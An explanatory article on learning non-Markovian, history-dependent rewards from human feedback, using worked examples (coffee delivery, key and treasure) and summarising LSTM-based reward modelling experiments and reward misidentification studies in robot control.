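# Learning history-dependent (non-Markovian) rewards from human feedback

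## What a reward model is, and what it assumes about the past

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on those predictions instead of a reward written in advance. Most reward models for robots, games and other control tasks score each moment of behaviour by itself and add up the scores. But many things people want can't be scored this way, because their value depends on what happened earlier. A delivery is worth something if somebody ordered it, and a dose of medicine helps only if the patient has not already had one. Such rewards are called history-dependent, or non-Markovian, and learning them from human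 judgements requires a reward model with some form of memory.

### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (2018), sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state sₜ, and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then supplies a numerical reward and the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return is the total reward of a trajectory. When a task has no natural end, each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

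In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go back to recharge. It earns one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it.

What an agent learns therefore depends on the reward, and good rewards are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid negative ones. RLHF replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. The survey traces the idea to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later and now covers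 many kinds of feedback, including rankings, numerical scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

### Fitting a reward to human judgements

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this scheme to deep neural networks. Its system runs three processes in parallel. The agent acts in an Atari game or a simulated robot body and adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips of one to two seconds. It also refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. The person can prefer one clip, call a tie, or declare the two incomparable, and the system discards incomparable pairs. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback sufficed for most of the benchmark tasks, and people judged less than 1% of what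 the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward function.

A person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. An additive assumption connects the two. The return G that the person attaches to a trajectory is taken to be a sum of separate rewards for its steps:

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ)

The reward model R takes only one state and one action as input, so it gives the same pair the same reward wherever the pair occurs in the trajectory.

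How the fitting works depends on the feedback. When people give scores, training minimises the squared error between predicted and given scores, which *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats as established practice. Comparisons need a rule that turns two returns into a probability of preferring one trajectory, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives its original form: every item i has a latent strength pᵢ greater than zero, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength is the exponential of a return, then for two segments A and B

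P(A preferred to B) = exp G(A) / [exp G(A) + exp G(B)]

Equal returns give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Because only the difference matters, adding a constant to both returns leaves the probability unchanged. Christiano's team therefore normalized the learned rewards to a mean of zero before training the agent on them.

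Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

Loss = −Σ [μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) log P(B preferred to A)]

Here μ is 1 for the segment the person chose and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, and training adjusts the two returns to better match the person's choice. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one segment is obviously better.

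The Bradley–Terry formula allows returns to be computed in any way, so the restriction comes from computing them as a sum of per-step rewards. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out that this sum assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally in the judgement. They doubt both assumptions because people watch a clip in order, so early events can affect how they rate later ones, and because people are very sensitive to striking moments.

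Christiano's team partly anticipated this. Their Atari reward model took the last four observations as input, and in a footnote they suggested a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, for rewards that depend on the whole sequence. Newer work has moved towards models that take sequences as input, but *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes models that score each state and action independently as the most common approach.

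Short clips can also leave out the history a person needs to judge them. Someone who watches two seconds of a robot setting down a cup cannot tell whether anyone asked for the cup a minute earlier, so no reward model, even one with memory, could learn the rule from such comparisons alone.

### Coffee, asked for and not

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. It is history-dependent if it also depends on earlier states and actions. In a standard example, from *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), an agent is rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone requested it earlier, perhaps within a set number of steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) adds the condition that nobody has served the request yet. This reward is not Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries.

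Arithmetic shows why a per-step model cannot express this reward. Suppose each episode has three steps. In the first, somebody either asks for coffee or doesn't, and the robot waits. In the second, nobody asks and the robot waits. In the third, the robot either delivers coffee or keeps waiting. The correct return is 1 if somebody asked and the robot delivered, and 0 in the other three cases. Let the model assign reward q to waiting while somebody is asking, n to waiting while nobody is, and d to delivering while nobody is.

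- No request, no delivery: the return is 3n, which should be 0, so n = 0.
- Request, no delivery: q + 2n should be 0, so q = 0.
- Delivery, no request: 2n + d should be 0, so d = 0.
- Request and delivery: q + n + d should be 1, but it is now 0.

If the four cases are equally common, the least-squares fit is q = d = 5/12 and n = −1/12. An agent trained on these rewards delivers coffee in the third step whether or not anybody asked, since delivering earns a reward of 5/12 and waiting earns −1/12. Gaon and Brafman expect a similar result when an agent receives the true reward but treats it as Markovian. The agent may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort a cup takes.

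Bacchus and colleagues formalized the problem as a decision process with non-Markovian reward. As in an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward depends on the whole history of states. The standard methods for finding a good policy no longer work, because they compute a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and here a state's value also depends on how the agent got there. The best action may also depend on the history, and searching directly over policies that map histories to actions takes a great deal of computation.

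### The hidden state

A reward rarely needs the whole of the past. For coffee it needs one fact, whether an order is outstanding. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, call such a summary the hidden state, h, and write the return as

G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The function δ updates the summary at every step, starting from a fixed value h₀. The return is still a sum of rewards with equal weights, so this form drops only the assumption that each reward does not depend on the past.

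The subscript is t + 1 because h changes first, then the reward is given, and then the environment moves to its next state. A delivery would therefore switch off a yes-or-no flag for "order outstanding" before the reward was given. If requests and deliveries fall on different steps, three values of h are enough: idle, outstanding and just served. A request moves h to outstanding. A delivery then moves it to just served, where R is 1, and at the next step h returns to idle unless a new request has come in. A delivery when h is idle leaves it at idle and earns no reward.

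h can be a fact about the world that the evaluator can detect but the state leaves out, like the outstanding order. It can also be something in the evaluator's mind, such as a bad mood caused by earlier events or an uneven memory of the trajectory. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) builds on this psychological interpretation. Its example is a person who reads a text produced by a language model and swings between opposite sentiments in different parts of it. The mathematics is the same under either interpretation, and Early and colleagues call the choice a matter of taste.

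Whether a reward is Markovian depends on how the state is described. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that affects the future. Adding h to the state, which is called state augmentation, makes the coffee reward depend only on the current state and action again. Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for a properly augmented process yields an optimal policy for the original one.

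The crude way to augment the state is to store the entire history. With ten states and four actions, there are about 10³² different histories of twenty steps, far too many to learn about one by one. Storing everything is also wasteful, since a reward for ever having reached some goal needs only one bit of memory. Bacchus and his co-authors instead wrote rewards as formulas in a logic of past events and gave an algorithm that works out which facts to store. In one of their examples, the agent is rewarded when Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. The original process has four states, one for each combination of P and Q, and the augmented process has twelve. Some rewards need a long memory. If the reward depends on whether P was true n steps ago, the agent has to remember whether P was true at each of the last n steps, and there are 2ⁿ possible combinations.

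The formula for h requires that h record events without influencing later states. Early and colleagues describe it as part of a second system that "spectates" on the environment without intervening. In ordinary partial observability, by contrast, the hidden variable helps determine what happens next. If the can-collecting robot could not read its own battery, the hidden charge would determine whether the next search ended in a breakdown, and the robot would have to guess the charge from indirect signs. The coffee robot's visible state is already enough to predict the next visible state as well as possible, and only predicting the reward requires more information. Gaon and Brafman also point out that, for rewards of this type, the missing variable changes deterministically, so an agent that knows the update rule can track it exactly although no sensor shows it.

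The condition fails more easily than the coffee example suggests. One use that Early's team propose for the formula is a household assistant whose owner gives satisfaction ratings that vary with mood. An owner in a bad mood may also go out or lock the kitchen. If the mood affects what the robot encounters next, the mood is part of the environment's dynamics, and the formula no longer applies.

State augmentation also assumes that somebody knows h and δ. That was reasonable in *Rewarding Behaviors*, because a designer had written the reward formula and an algorithm could derive the necessary memory from it. In reward modelling, the learner has no formula, only scores or comparisons of trajectories, from which it must infer what to remember, how to update that memory and what reward to give. It can train a network that carries a memory forward, or infer a reward machine, which is a finite-state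 machine that takes events as input, outputs rewards and uses its current state as the memory.

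## The key and the treasure: how a model without memory goes wrong

A small invented task shows what an agent learns when its reward model lacks the memory that the reward requires. An episode has five steps, and the agent spends each one in a key zone, in a treasure zone or elsewhere. It can start in any of these places, and between steps it can stay or move to any other. A step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has been in the key zone earlier in the episode. All other steps give 0. The best plan is to spend the first step in the key zone and the other four in the treasure zone, for a return of 4.

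This example is a small version of the Key task that Early and colleagues built in simulation. In that task too, the state shows only the agent's position, and a model without memory predicted returns much less accurately than models with one. The hidden state is one bit recording whether the agent has the key. A model with that bit can assign 1 to a treasure step when the bit is on and 0 to every other step, which gives the correct return for all 243 possible trajectories. A model that scores each step by its zone alone has only three adjustable values: k for a key step, T for a treasure step and e for a step elsewhere.

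### Two comparisons that contradict each other

Suppose an evaluator who knows the rule compares the best trajectory with two worthless ones.

- Five key steps return 0, so the model needs k + 4T > 5k, which means T > k.
- Five treasure steps return 0, so the model needs k + 4T > 5T, which means k > T.

No two numbers satisfy both conditions, even though the evaluator made no mistake and both answers follow from one simple rule. The contradiction arises because the model has to add up fixed rewards.

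Some methods, such as the one in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), discount the step rewards before adding them. With a discount factor γ, the first comparison requires (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)(T − k) > 0 and the second requires k − T > 0. The sum of powers is positive, so the first condition reduces to T > k, which still contradicts the second. Any other positive weights on the five steps produce the same contradiction, so counting the end of a clip more heavily than the beginning doesn't help.

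Training doesn't stop at a contradiction. It settles on a compromise. Write d for the gap T − k. The best trajectory then leads five key steps by 4d and trails five treasure steps by d. If the two comparisons count equally, the Bradley–Terry loss is

Loss = log(1 + e⁻⁴ᵈ) + log(1 + eᵈ)

and its minimum is at d ≈ 0.43. At that point the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85 in the first comparison and 0.39 in the second, so in the second it gives the wrong answer 0.61. The first comparison pulls harder because its two trajectories differ in four steps, while those in the second differ in only one.

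The comparisons determine only the gap between k and T. If e stays at 0 and the gap splits evenly around it, a treasure step is worth about 0.215 and a key step about −0.215. An agent trained on these rewards treats fetching the key as a penalty, so it goes straight to the treasure, stays there for all five steps and earns no true reward. Heavy discounting reverses the error. When γ is below about 0.52, the last four steps together weigh less than the first, so k is greater than T and the agent spends the whole episode in the key zone, which also earns no true reward.

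### A perfect fit and a useless agent

In that example the loss at least showed that something was wrong, since the model got one of its two comparisons wrong. With other feedback there is no such warning. Suppose the evaluator scores three trajectories, and training looks for rewards that add up to the scores:

| Trajectory | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| One key step, then four treasure steps | 4 | 4 |
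| Four treasure steps, then one elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| One key step, then four elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| Five key steps (not in the training data) | 0 | 16 |

The first three rows give the equations k + 4T = 4, 4T + e = 0 and k + 4e = 0. Their only solution, k = 3.2, T = 0.2 and e = −0.8, reproduces every score exactly. But an agent trained on these rewards stays in the key zone, because a key step is worth sixteen times as much as a treasure step. The model predicts a return of 16 for this behavior, but the true return is 0. None of the scored trajectories had more than one key step, so the data did not rule out this prediction.

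A reward model trained on a large dataset can also predict preferences well and still produce an agent that behaves badly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. The learned reward models picked the better trajectory in 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons. Yet agents trained on those models succeeded far less often than agents trained on the true reward: 10% against 83% for reaching, 60% against 99% for feeding, and 1% against 97% for scratching. The reaching robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward,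 so the agents did not fail because they optimised the learned reward poorly.

Those models' inputs included everything the true reward depended on, so missing memory was not the cause either. The experiment shows that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak test of a reward model. The test trajectories resemble the training trajectories, but maximising the learned reward drives the agent towards behaviour that neither set contains.

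If we add a fourth scored trajectory to the three in the table, with four treasure steps followed by one key step, its return is 0 because the key comes too late. It contains the same steps as the best trajectory, so the model must predict k + 4T for both, although their true returns are 0 and 4. The least-squares fit predicts 2 for each. This halves all three rewards, and the agent still stays in the key zone. If the evaluator compares these two trajectories directly, the Bradley–Terry model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred, whatever the values of k and T. Discounting can give them different predicted returns because it makes the position of a step matter, but it ranks them correctly only if k > T, and then five key steps again outrank the best trajectory.

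The usual per-step model also takes the agent's action as input, so it can reward the move from the key zone to the treasure zone, which satisfies both of the original comparisons. It fails once the agent makes a detour. The trajectory "elsewhere, key, elsewhere, treasure, elsewhere" returns 1 and "elsewhere, treasure, elsewhere, key, elsewhere" returns 0, but both contain the same moves, so the model gives them the same total reward. A model that takes the last few observations as input, like the four-frame Atari model that Christiano's team used, can handle short detours. It fails when the detour is longer than its window, because the visit to the key zone is no longer in its input.

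### Why more feedback does not help

In practice the evaluator would see the agent sitting in the key zone, give that behaviour a low score and refit the model. Adding a trajectory of five key steps, scored at 0, to the three in the table changes the least-squares fit to k ≈ 0.09 and T ≈ 0.51, so the agent moves to the treasure zone for all five steps. The evaluator scores that at 0 as well. T falls to 0.28, which is still the highest of the three rewards, so the agent repeats the behaviour. Once the evaluator has scored five treasure steps four times, k overtakes T and the agent goes back to the key zone.

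No amount of feedback ends this cycle. Unless two zones tie exactly for the highest reward, a model that scores zones separately assigns its highest return to the trajectory that spends all five steps in the highest-reward zone. Feedback can change which zone the agent stays in, but the true return is 0 for staying in any of the three.

Even complete and error-free data lead to the same result. Fitting the model by least squares to the true returns of all 243 trajectories gives k ≈ 0.22, T ≈ 0.37 and e ≈ −0.11. The predicted return is 1.86 for five treasure steps and 1.70 for the best trajectory, so the agent never fetches the key. Repeating the two original comparisons a thousand times each leaves the gap d at 0.43, but changing their proportions changes d. If the second comparison is more than four times as common as the first, k rises above T and the agent switches zones. More data make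 the estimates of k, T and e more precise, but no values of these parameters can represent the rule.

The models that Tien's team studied, by contrast, could have represented the true reward but learned something that was only correlated with it in the data. In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward moving the spoon as far as possible in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. Feedback on trajectories that put the spoon behind the head could correct this, and Tien and colleagues recommend broader data and methods that choose which trajectories to ask about. Broader data can reveal the problem in a model without memory but can't fix it. The model's perfect fit to three trajectories did not reveal the problem, but its fit to all 243 explains only about a quarter of the variation in returns.

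### Order, counting, elapsed time and one-off events

The key-and-treasure rule is about order, and rules about order can be subtler than "first this, then that". *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) sorts 245 descriptions of robot missions from the robotics literature into 22 recurring patterns. It points out that "visit the kitchen and the office" is ambiguous. The instruction may allow any order, or it may require a visit to the office at some point after the kitchen. A stricter reading forbids entering the office before the kitchen, and the strictest also forbids going back to the kitchen before visiting the office. If two trajectories contain the same number of steps in each room, a model that scores rooms one step at a time gives them the same total, even if only one of them followed the required order.

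The same catalogue has patterns for doing something at most, at least or exactly a given number of times. One example is a cleaning robot that should not clean a room more than three times. A per-step model gives every cleaning the same value, so if the first is worth doing, the agent has no reason to stop after the third. To represent this limit, the model would need to remember a count. Other tasks require remembering a continuous quantity. In the Charger task designed by Early's team, a treasure step gives more reward the longer the agent has already spent in a charging zone. The charge grows by 0.02 per step up to a maximum of 1, so a full charge takes fifty steps.

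The reward in their Timer task depends on elapsed time. A step at the treasure earns −1 during the first fifty steps of the episode and +1 after that, and the agent's position doesn't indicate the time. If the training trajectories visit the treasure equally often in both halves, a memoryless model is likely to value it at about zero. Adding a clock to the state solves that problem, but often the reward depends on the time since some event. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that earns a reward for ensuring that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. A model that attaches a reward to taking a pill would also reward a second pill an hour later. To avoid this, it must track the time since the last pill.

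Other goals matter only the first time the agent achieves them, which is another case that Thiébaux and colleagues list. A model without memory still rewards them every time. Bacchus and colleagues observed that rewarding every state in which a goal holds gives the agent an incentive to keep the goal true all the time, which is why the agent in the table stayed in the key zone. Their logic of past events can express alternatives, such as rewarding the goal only the first time or at most once every k steps.

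*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that such tasks are more common than Markovian ones, partly because people naturally describe tasks as sequences of subtasks or milestones. Menghi's catalogue fits that view, but it also contains rules that need no memory, such as never entering a certain room. A fixed penalty for each step in the room is enough to discourage entering it.

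### When a model without memory is good enough

Some rewards depend only on the present. Bacchus and his co-authors give the example of navigation, where each location can have its own value. In other tasks the past matters, but the state already contains a record of it. Early's team tested this with a switch that determined whether a number counted towards the return. A memoryless model recovered the rewards when every step showed the switch's position, but failed when the steps showed only presses of the button that flipped it. Similarly, a camera image that shows the key in the robot's hand would make the treasure reward Markovian.

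The environment can also enforce the right history. If a locked door keeps the agent out of the treasure zone until it has visited the key zone, every treasure step follows a key step, and the rewards k = 0, T = 1 and e = 0 are correct for every trajectory the agent can produce. The model still hasn't learned the rule, and the same rewards would fail in a building without the door. A one-off reward is similarly harmless if the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, because the agent can't collect the reward twice.

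In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no Markovian reward. In small environments, their efficient algorithms can decide whether a particular task has one. For comparisons of trajectories, the algorithm turns each comparison into a linear inequality in the step rewards, as in the two comparisons above. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If no positive margin exists, no Markovian reward fits. For the key and the treasure, adding T − k > 0 to k − T > 0 gives 0 > 0, so no rewards satisfy both inequalities.

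The result of such a check depends on which comparisons it includes. If the evaluator had compared the best trajectory only with the second and third rows of the table, the inequalities would have been k > e and T > e. Many rewards satisfy both, but under any of them, barring an exact tie, the agent still spends the whole episode in one zone. The check can also fail for reasons unrelated to memory, because people make mistakes and their inconsistent answers can produce contradictory inequalities. Asking several people the same questions helps distinguish the two causes, because careless errors tend to disappear in the majority answer, while contradictions caused by missing memory remain.

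## Learning a hidden memory from scores of whole trajectories

One bit of memory is enough to model the reward in the key-and-treasure task, but whoever builds that model has to know about the key. Early and colleagues showed that a neural network can learn what to remember from trajectories and their total scores alone. Their training data did not show which steps had earned the reward or that a key existed.

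### Labels on bags

Their method comes from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which training data are grouped into bags. Each bag contains several instances, and only the bag has a label. For example, a pathologist might label a tissue slide as cancerous without marking where the tumour is. If a program cuts the slide into small image patches, the slide is the bag and the patches are the instances. The program learns only from the slide labels, and any patch labels are used only to test the result.

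Scored trajectories have the same structure. The trajectory is the bag, its state-action pairs are the instances, the return is the bag's label, and the step rewards are the labels nobody has seen. The simplest multiple-instance methods treat the items in a bag as independent and unordered, which amounts to a reward model without memory. Early's team kept the order and added the hidden state h. Training minimises the squared error in the predicted returns:

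Loss = Σᵢ [Gᵢ − Σₜ R′(sₜ, aₜ, h′ₜ₊₁)]², where h′ₜ₊₁ = δ′(h′ₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here i indexes the scored trajectories, and a prime marks what the model must learn: the reward function R′, the update rule δ′ and the starting memory h′₀. If the model predicts 3 for a trajectory with a score of 4, that trajectory adds 1 to the loss. Training adjusts the rewards and the memory updates together.

A trajectory's total score doesn't determine which steps earned the reward. In the five-step example, a model could give one point to each of the four treasure steps, or all four points to the last step, and fit the score of 4 equally well. With enough memory, it could put the whole score on the last step of every trajectory. A model that fits the total scores well may therefore still get the step rewards wrong.

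### Four networks

To carry the memory, Early's team used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. It updates each number roughly like this:

new memory = keep × old memory + write × new content

"Keep" and "write" are gates, values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and its memory. Another gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. To remember a key, an LSTM can hold "keep" near 1 and "write" near 0 everywhere except in the key zone, where it raises "write" to near 1 and stores a 1. The 1 then stays in memory until the episode ends. Training finds the weights that make the gates behave this way.

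The team preferred LSTMs to transformers because a transformer has no compact memory, carried forward in time, that could serve as h. It relates the steps of a sequence to one another directly instead.

Early and colleagues compared four networks. Each begins with a feature extractor, which turns a step into a list of numbers (32 in the simpler tasks), and ends with a "head" that makes the prediction. The networks differ in what the head receives and what it predicts.

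The memoryless network passes the features of each step straight to the head, which outputs a reward for that step. The sum of these rewards is the predicted return. This is the standard reward model, and it served as the baseline.

The Embedding Space LSTM, an existing design, processes the whole trajectory and passes only the final memory to the head, which outputs the return. It produces no step rewards, so the team applied the head to the memory after every step to get a partial return g′ₜ, then calculated each step's reward as r′ₜ = g′ₜ − g′ₜ₋₁, with g′₀ = 0. For one key step followed by four treasure steps, the correct partial returns are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the differences are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. But training fits only the last partial return to the score, so a network that output 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 would fit perfectly while assigning three of the four points to picking up the key.

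The Instance Space LSTM removes the subtraction. Its head outputs a reward at every step, and the network adds these up to predict the return, so training on the error in that prediction directly adjusts the step rewards. The memory is still the head's only input, so it has to hold the agent's current position as well as its past.

The fourth network adds a skip connection, a link that carries the current step's features around the LSTM to the head. In the simpler tasks, the head receives 34 numbers (32 features and two memory values). Because the head gets the current features directly, the memory needs to record only earlier steps.

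### Five tasks

The Timer, Key and Charger tasks take place in a small square world, as does a fourth task, Moving, in which the treasure zone drifts left and right at a constant speed. In all four, the state contains only the agent's coordinates, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The fifth task modifies Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. In the modified version, the craft has to stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover above it until step 500. None of the eight numbers in the state records the time spent on the pad.

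All scores were oracle labels, which a program computed from the true reward. For each of the four small tasks, the team generated 5,000 trajectories of random actions and filtered them to get a wide range of outcomes. Random actions would almost never complete the Lunar Lander task, so for that task they used 9,762 trajectories from agents being trained on the true reward. They acknowledge that this may look backwards, since a reward model is supposed to come before the agent.

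They trained each network ten times on each task. The first table gives the average squared error in the predicted returns on trajectories not used in training.

| Return error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
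| With skip connection | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

On Key, an error of 7.764 means that the memoryless network typically missed the return by about 2.8 points. The network with the skip connection missed it by about 0.6. On Timer the misses were about 11.4 and 0.8 points. (For Lunar Lander the team divided all rewards by 100 before training, so that column is on a different scale.)

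The second table gives the squared error in the rewards for single steps, which the networks were not trained on. The Lunar Lander figures are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Reward error | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
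| With skip connection | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

The Embedding Space LSTM predicted returns best on Key and Lunar Lander, but its step rewards were often useless. On Timer, where every true reward is −1, 0 or 1, its step rewards were typically off by about ten. All its training trajectories there were 100 steps long, so its head had never learned what to output after only 20 or 60 steps.

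Memory alone did not always improve the predicted step rewards either. On Timer and Moving, the Instance Space LSTM was no more accurate than the memoryless network, and only adding the skip connection improved accuracy. On Lunar Lander, the skip connection made no clear difference to the reward error, although it cut the return error by more than three quarters.

The Lunar Lander column also overstates the method's performance, because it averages only the best five of the ten training runs. Many runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, little better than a model with no memory. These runs tended to predict negative rewards for some steps and inflated positive ones for others. The team knew that the true rewards were all positive, so they had already added an output function that discourages negative predictions. They also chose the best five runs by reward error. Someone using human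 scores couldn't measure reward error, but could still identify the stuck runs by their high return errors and discard them.

### Giving the memory to the agent

As with the coffee robot, a correct reward is not enough to train the agent. In the Key task, an agent that sees only its coordinates cannot base its actions on whether it has the key.

Early and colleagues therefore used the trained LSTM twice, to compute rewards and to supply the missing part of the state. They placed it between the agent and the environment, where it runs through the same cycle at every step:

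1. The agent acts, and the LSTM updates its memory from the state and the action.
2. The head computes a reward from the current step and the updated memory.
3. The agent receives this reward, together with an observation that has the memory's two numbers appended to it.

The memory returns to h′₀ at the start of each episode. In the square world, the agent thus sees four numbers instead of two. This is the state augmentation of Bacchus and colleagues, except that the extra variables come from training instead of a written formula. Because the augmentation happens outside the agent, the team could use ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms unchanged.

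They scored the resulting agents with the true reward. Among the agents with learned rewards, those that used the skip-connection network did best. The team also trained agents on the true reward but withheld the hidden state, and these performed poorly. Their rewards were correct at every step, so the missing hidden state must have caused the failure.

### A learned reward that beat the true one

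On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection network earned more true reward than agents given the true reward and the true hidden state. The difference on Lunar Lander came mostly from hovering. With each of the three LSTM designs, agents learned to collect the full reward for staying on the pad, but only those trained with the skip-connection network reliably learned to take off and hover.

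The team thinks this happened because errors in the learned reward accidentally made it easier to learn from. The true reward doesn't vary with position inside the hover zone, but the learned one was higher in the upper half. An agent whose actions are partly random is less likely to drop out of the zone if it stays well above the lower edge. The learned reward also gave partial credit for positions between the pad and the hover zone, which could guide the craft upwards, and small penalties near the borders of the world, where episodes end early.

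The format of the hidden state may also have contributed. In Timer and Lunar Lander, the true hidden state is a raw count that reaches 100 in one task and 50 in the other, while the coordinates given alongside it are about 1. Neural networks often learn poorly from inputs on such different scales. The learned model did not beat the true one in the other three tasks, where the true hidden state consists of numbers between −1 and 1. Early and colleagues suggest more generally that the learned states were easier for the agents to use.

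Nothing in the training objective favours helpful errors over harmful ones like those that misled the robots of Tien and colleagues.

### What the memory contained

Because the memory held only two numbers, the team could plot every memory state as a point. For Key, the points formed one group for having the key and another for not having it. For Timer, they lay along a curve in order of time, with a thin stretch around step 50, where the treasure changes from harmful to valuable. For Lunar Lander, they split according to whether the craft had completed its 50 steps on the pad.

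Charger requires more than an on-off memory. If travel takes six of the 100 steps, an agent that charges for c steps and spends the rest in the treasure zone earns 0.02c × (94 − c), which is highest at c = 47, just short of a full charge. This gives a return of 44.2, the same as the best trajectory the team designed by hand to probe the model. The team could read the charge level from the plotted memory states, and the model placed the best moment to stop charging at about the right time.

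Another hand-designed trajectory exposed a fault in the Key model. The agent went to the treasure zone without the key and stayed there, for a true return of 0. Over time the memory drifted from the "no key" region into the "key" region, and the model began to predict rewards. The training data probably caused this. The team had made sure that half of the trajectories reached the treasure after collecting the key, but they had set no quota for trajectories that reached it without the key. Probably few trajectories stayed there without the key, so the model learned to associate time in the treasure zone with having it. The team suggest adding more trajectories like this one.

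Tien and colleagues found this kind of error in models that needed no memory, and in both cases a low average error on test trajectories hides it. An agent can also exploit it easily, since going straight to the treasure is simpler than fetching the key first.

### From computed scores to human ones

No person scored a trajectory in these experiments. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped the scores of randomly chosen trajectories in the four small tasks. On nearly every measure, the skip-connection network did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect data only when at least 30% of its scores were swapped. The exception was the reward error on Timer, where the effect of noise was erratic. Random swaps are a mild test, though, because people also make systematic errors, and the team discuss how human memory can distort ratings.

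People would also find it hard to give such scores, because the returns are precise numbers, such as 44.2, and the networks had thousands of them for each task. The team note that comparisons or coarse labels such as "good" and "bad" are easier for people to give, but that using them would require a different loss. The Bradley–Terry loss would work for comparisons, since it needs only two predicted returns. Kim and colleagues later used an LSTM as a baseline on human comparisons.

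The experiments depended on knowing the true reward in other ways too. The team made two choices that would be impossible with an unknown reward: they limited the memory to two numbers because they knew that two would suffice, and they balanced the data for Key by checking which trajectories had collected the key. The tasks were also small, with at most eight numbers in the state and no camera images. The team did not alternate between improving the agent and collecting new scores.

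More recent work has addressed the labels, but mostly without modelling memory. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked people to rate robot behaviour on a short scale. Their method, R4, takes one trajectory from each rating class, predicts the return of each, ranks the predictions and penalises the squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. R4 learned better rewards than an earlier rating-based method, although participants differed a good deal. Participants reported that rating took little mental effort. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the human raters with AI models that interpret images.

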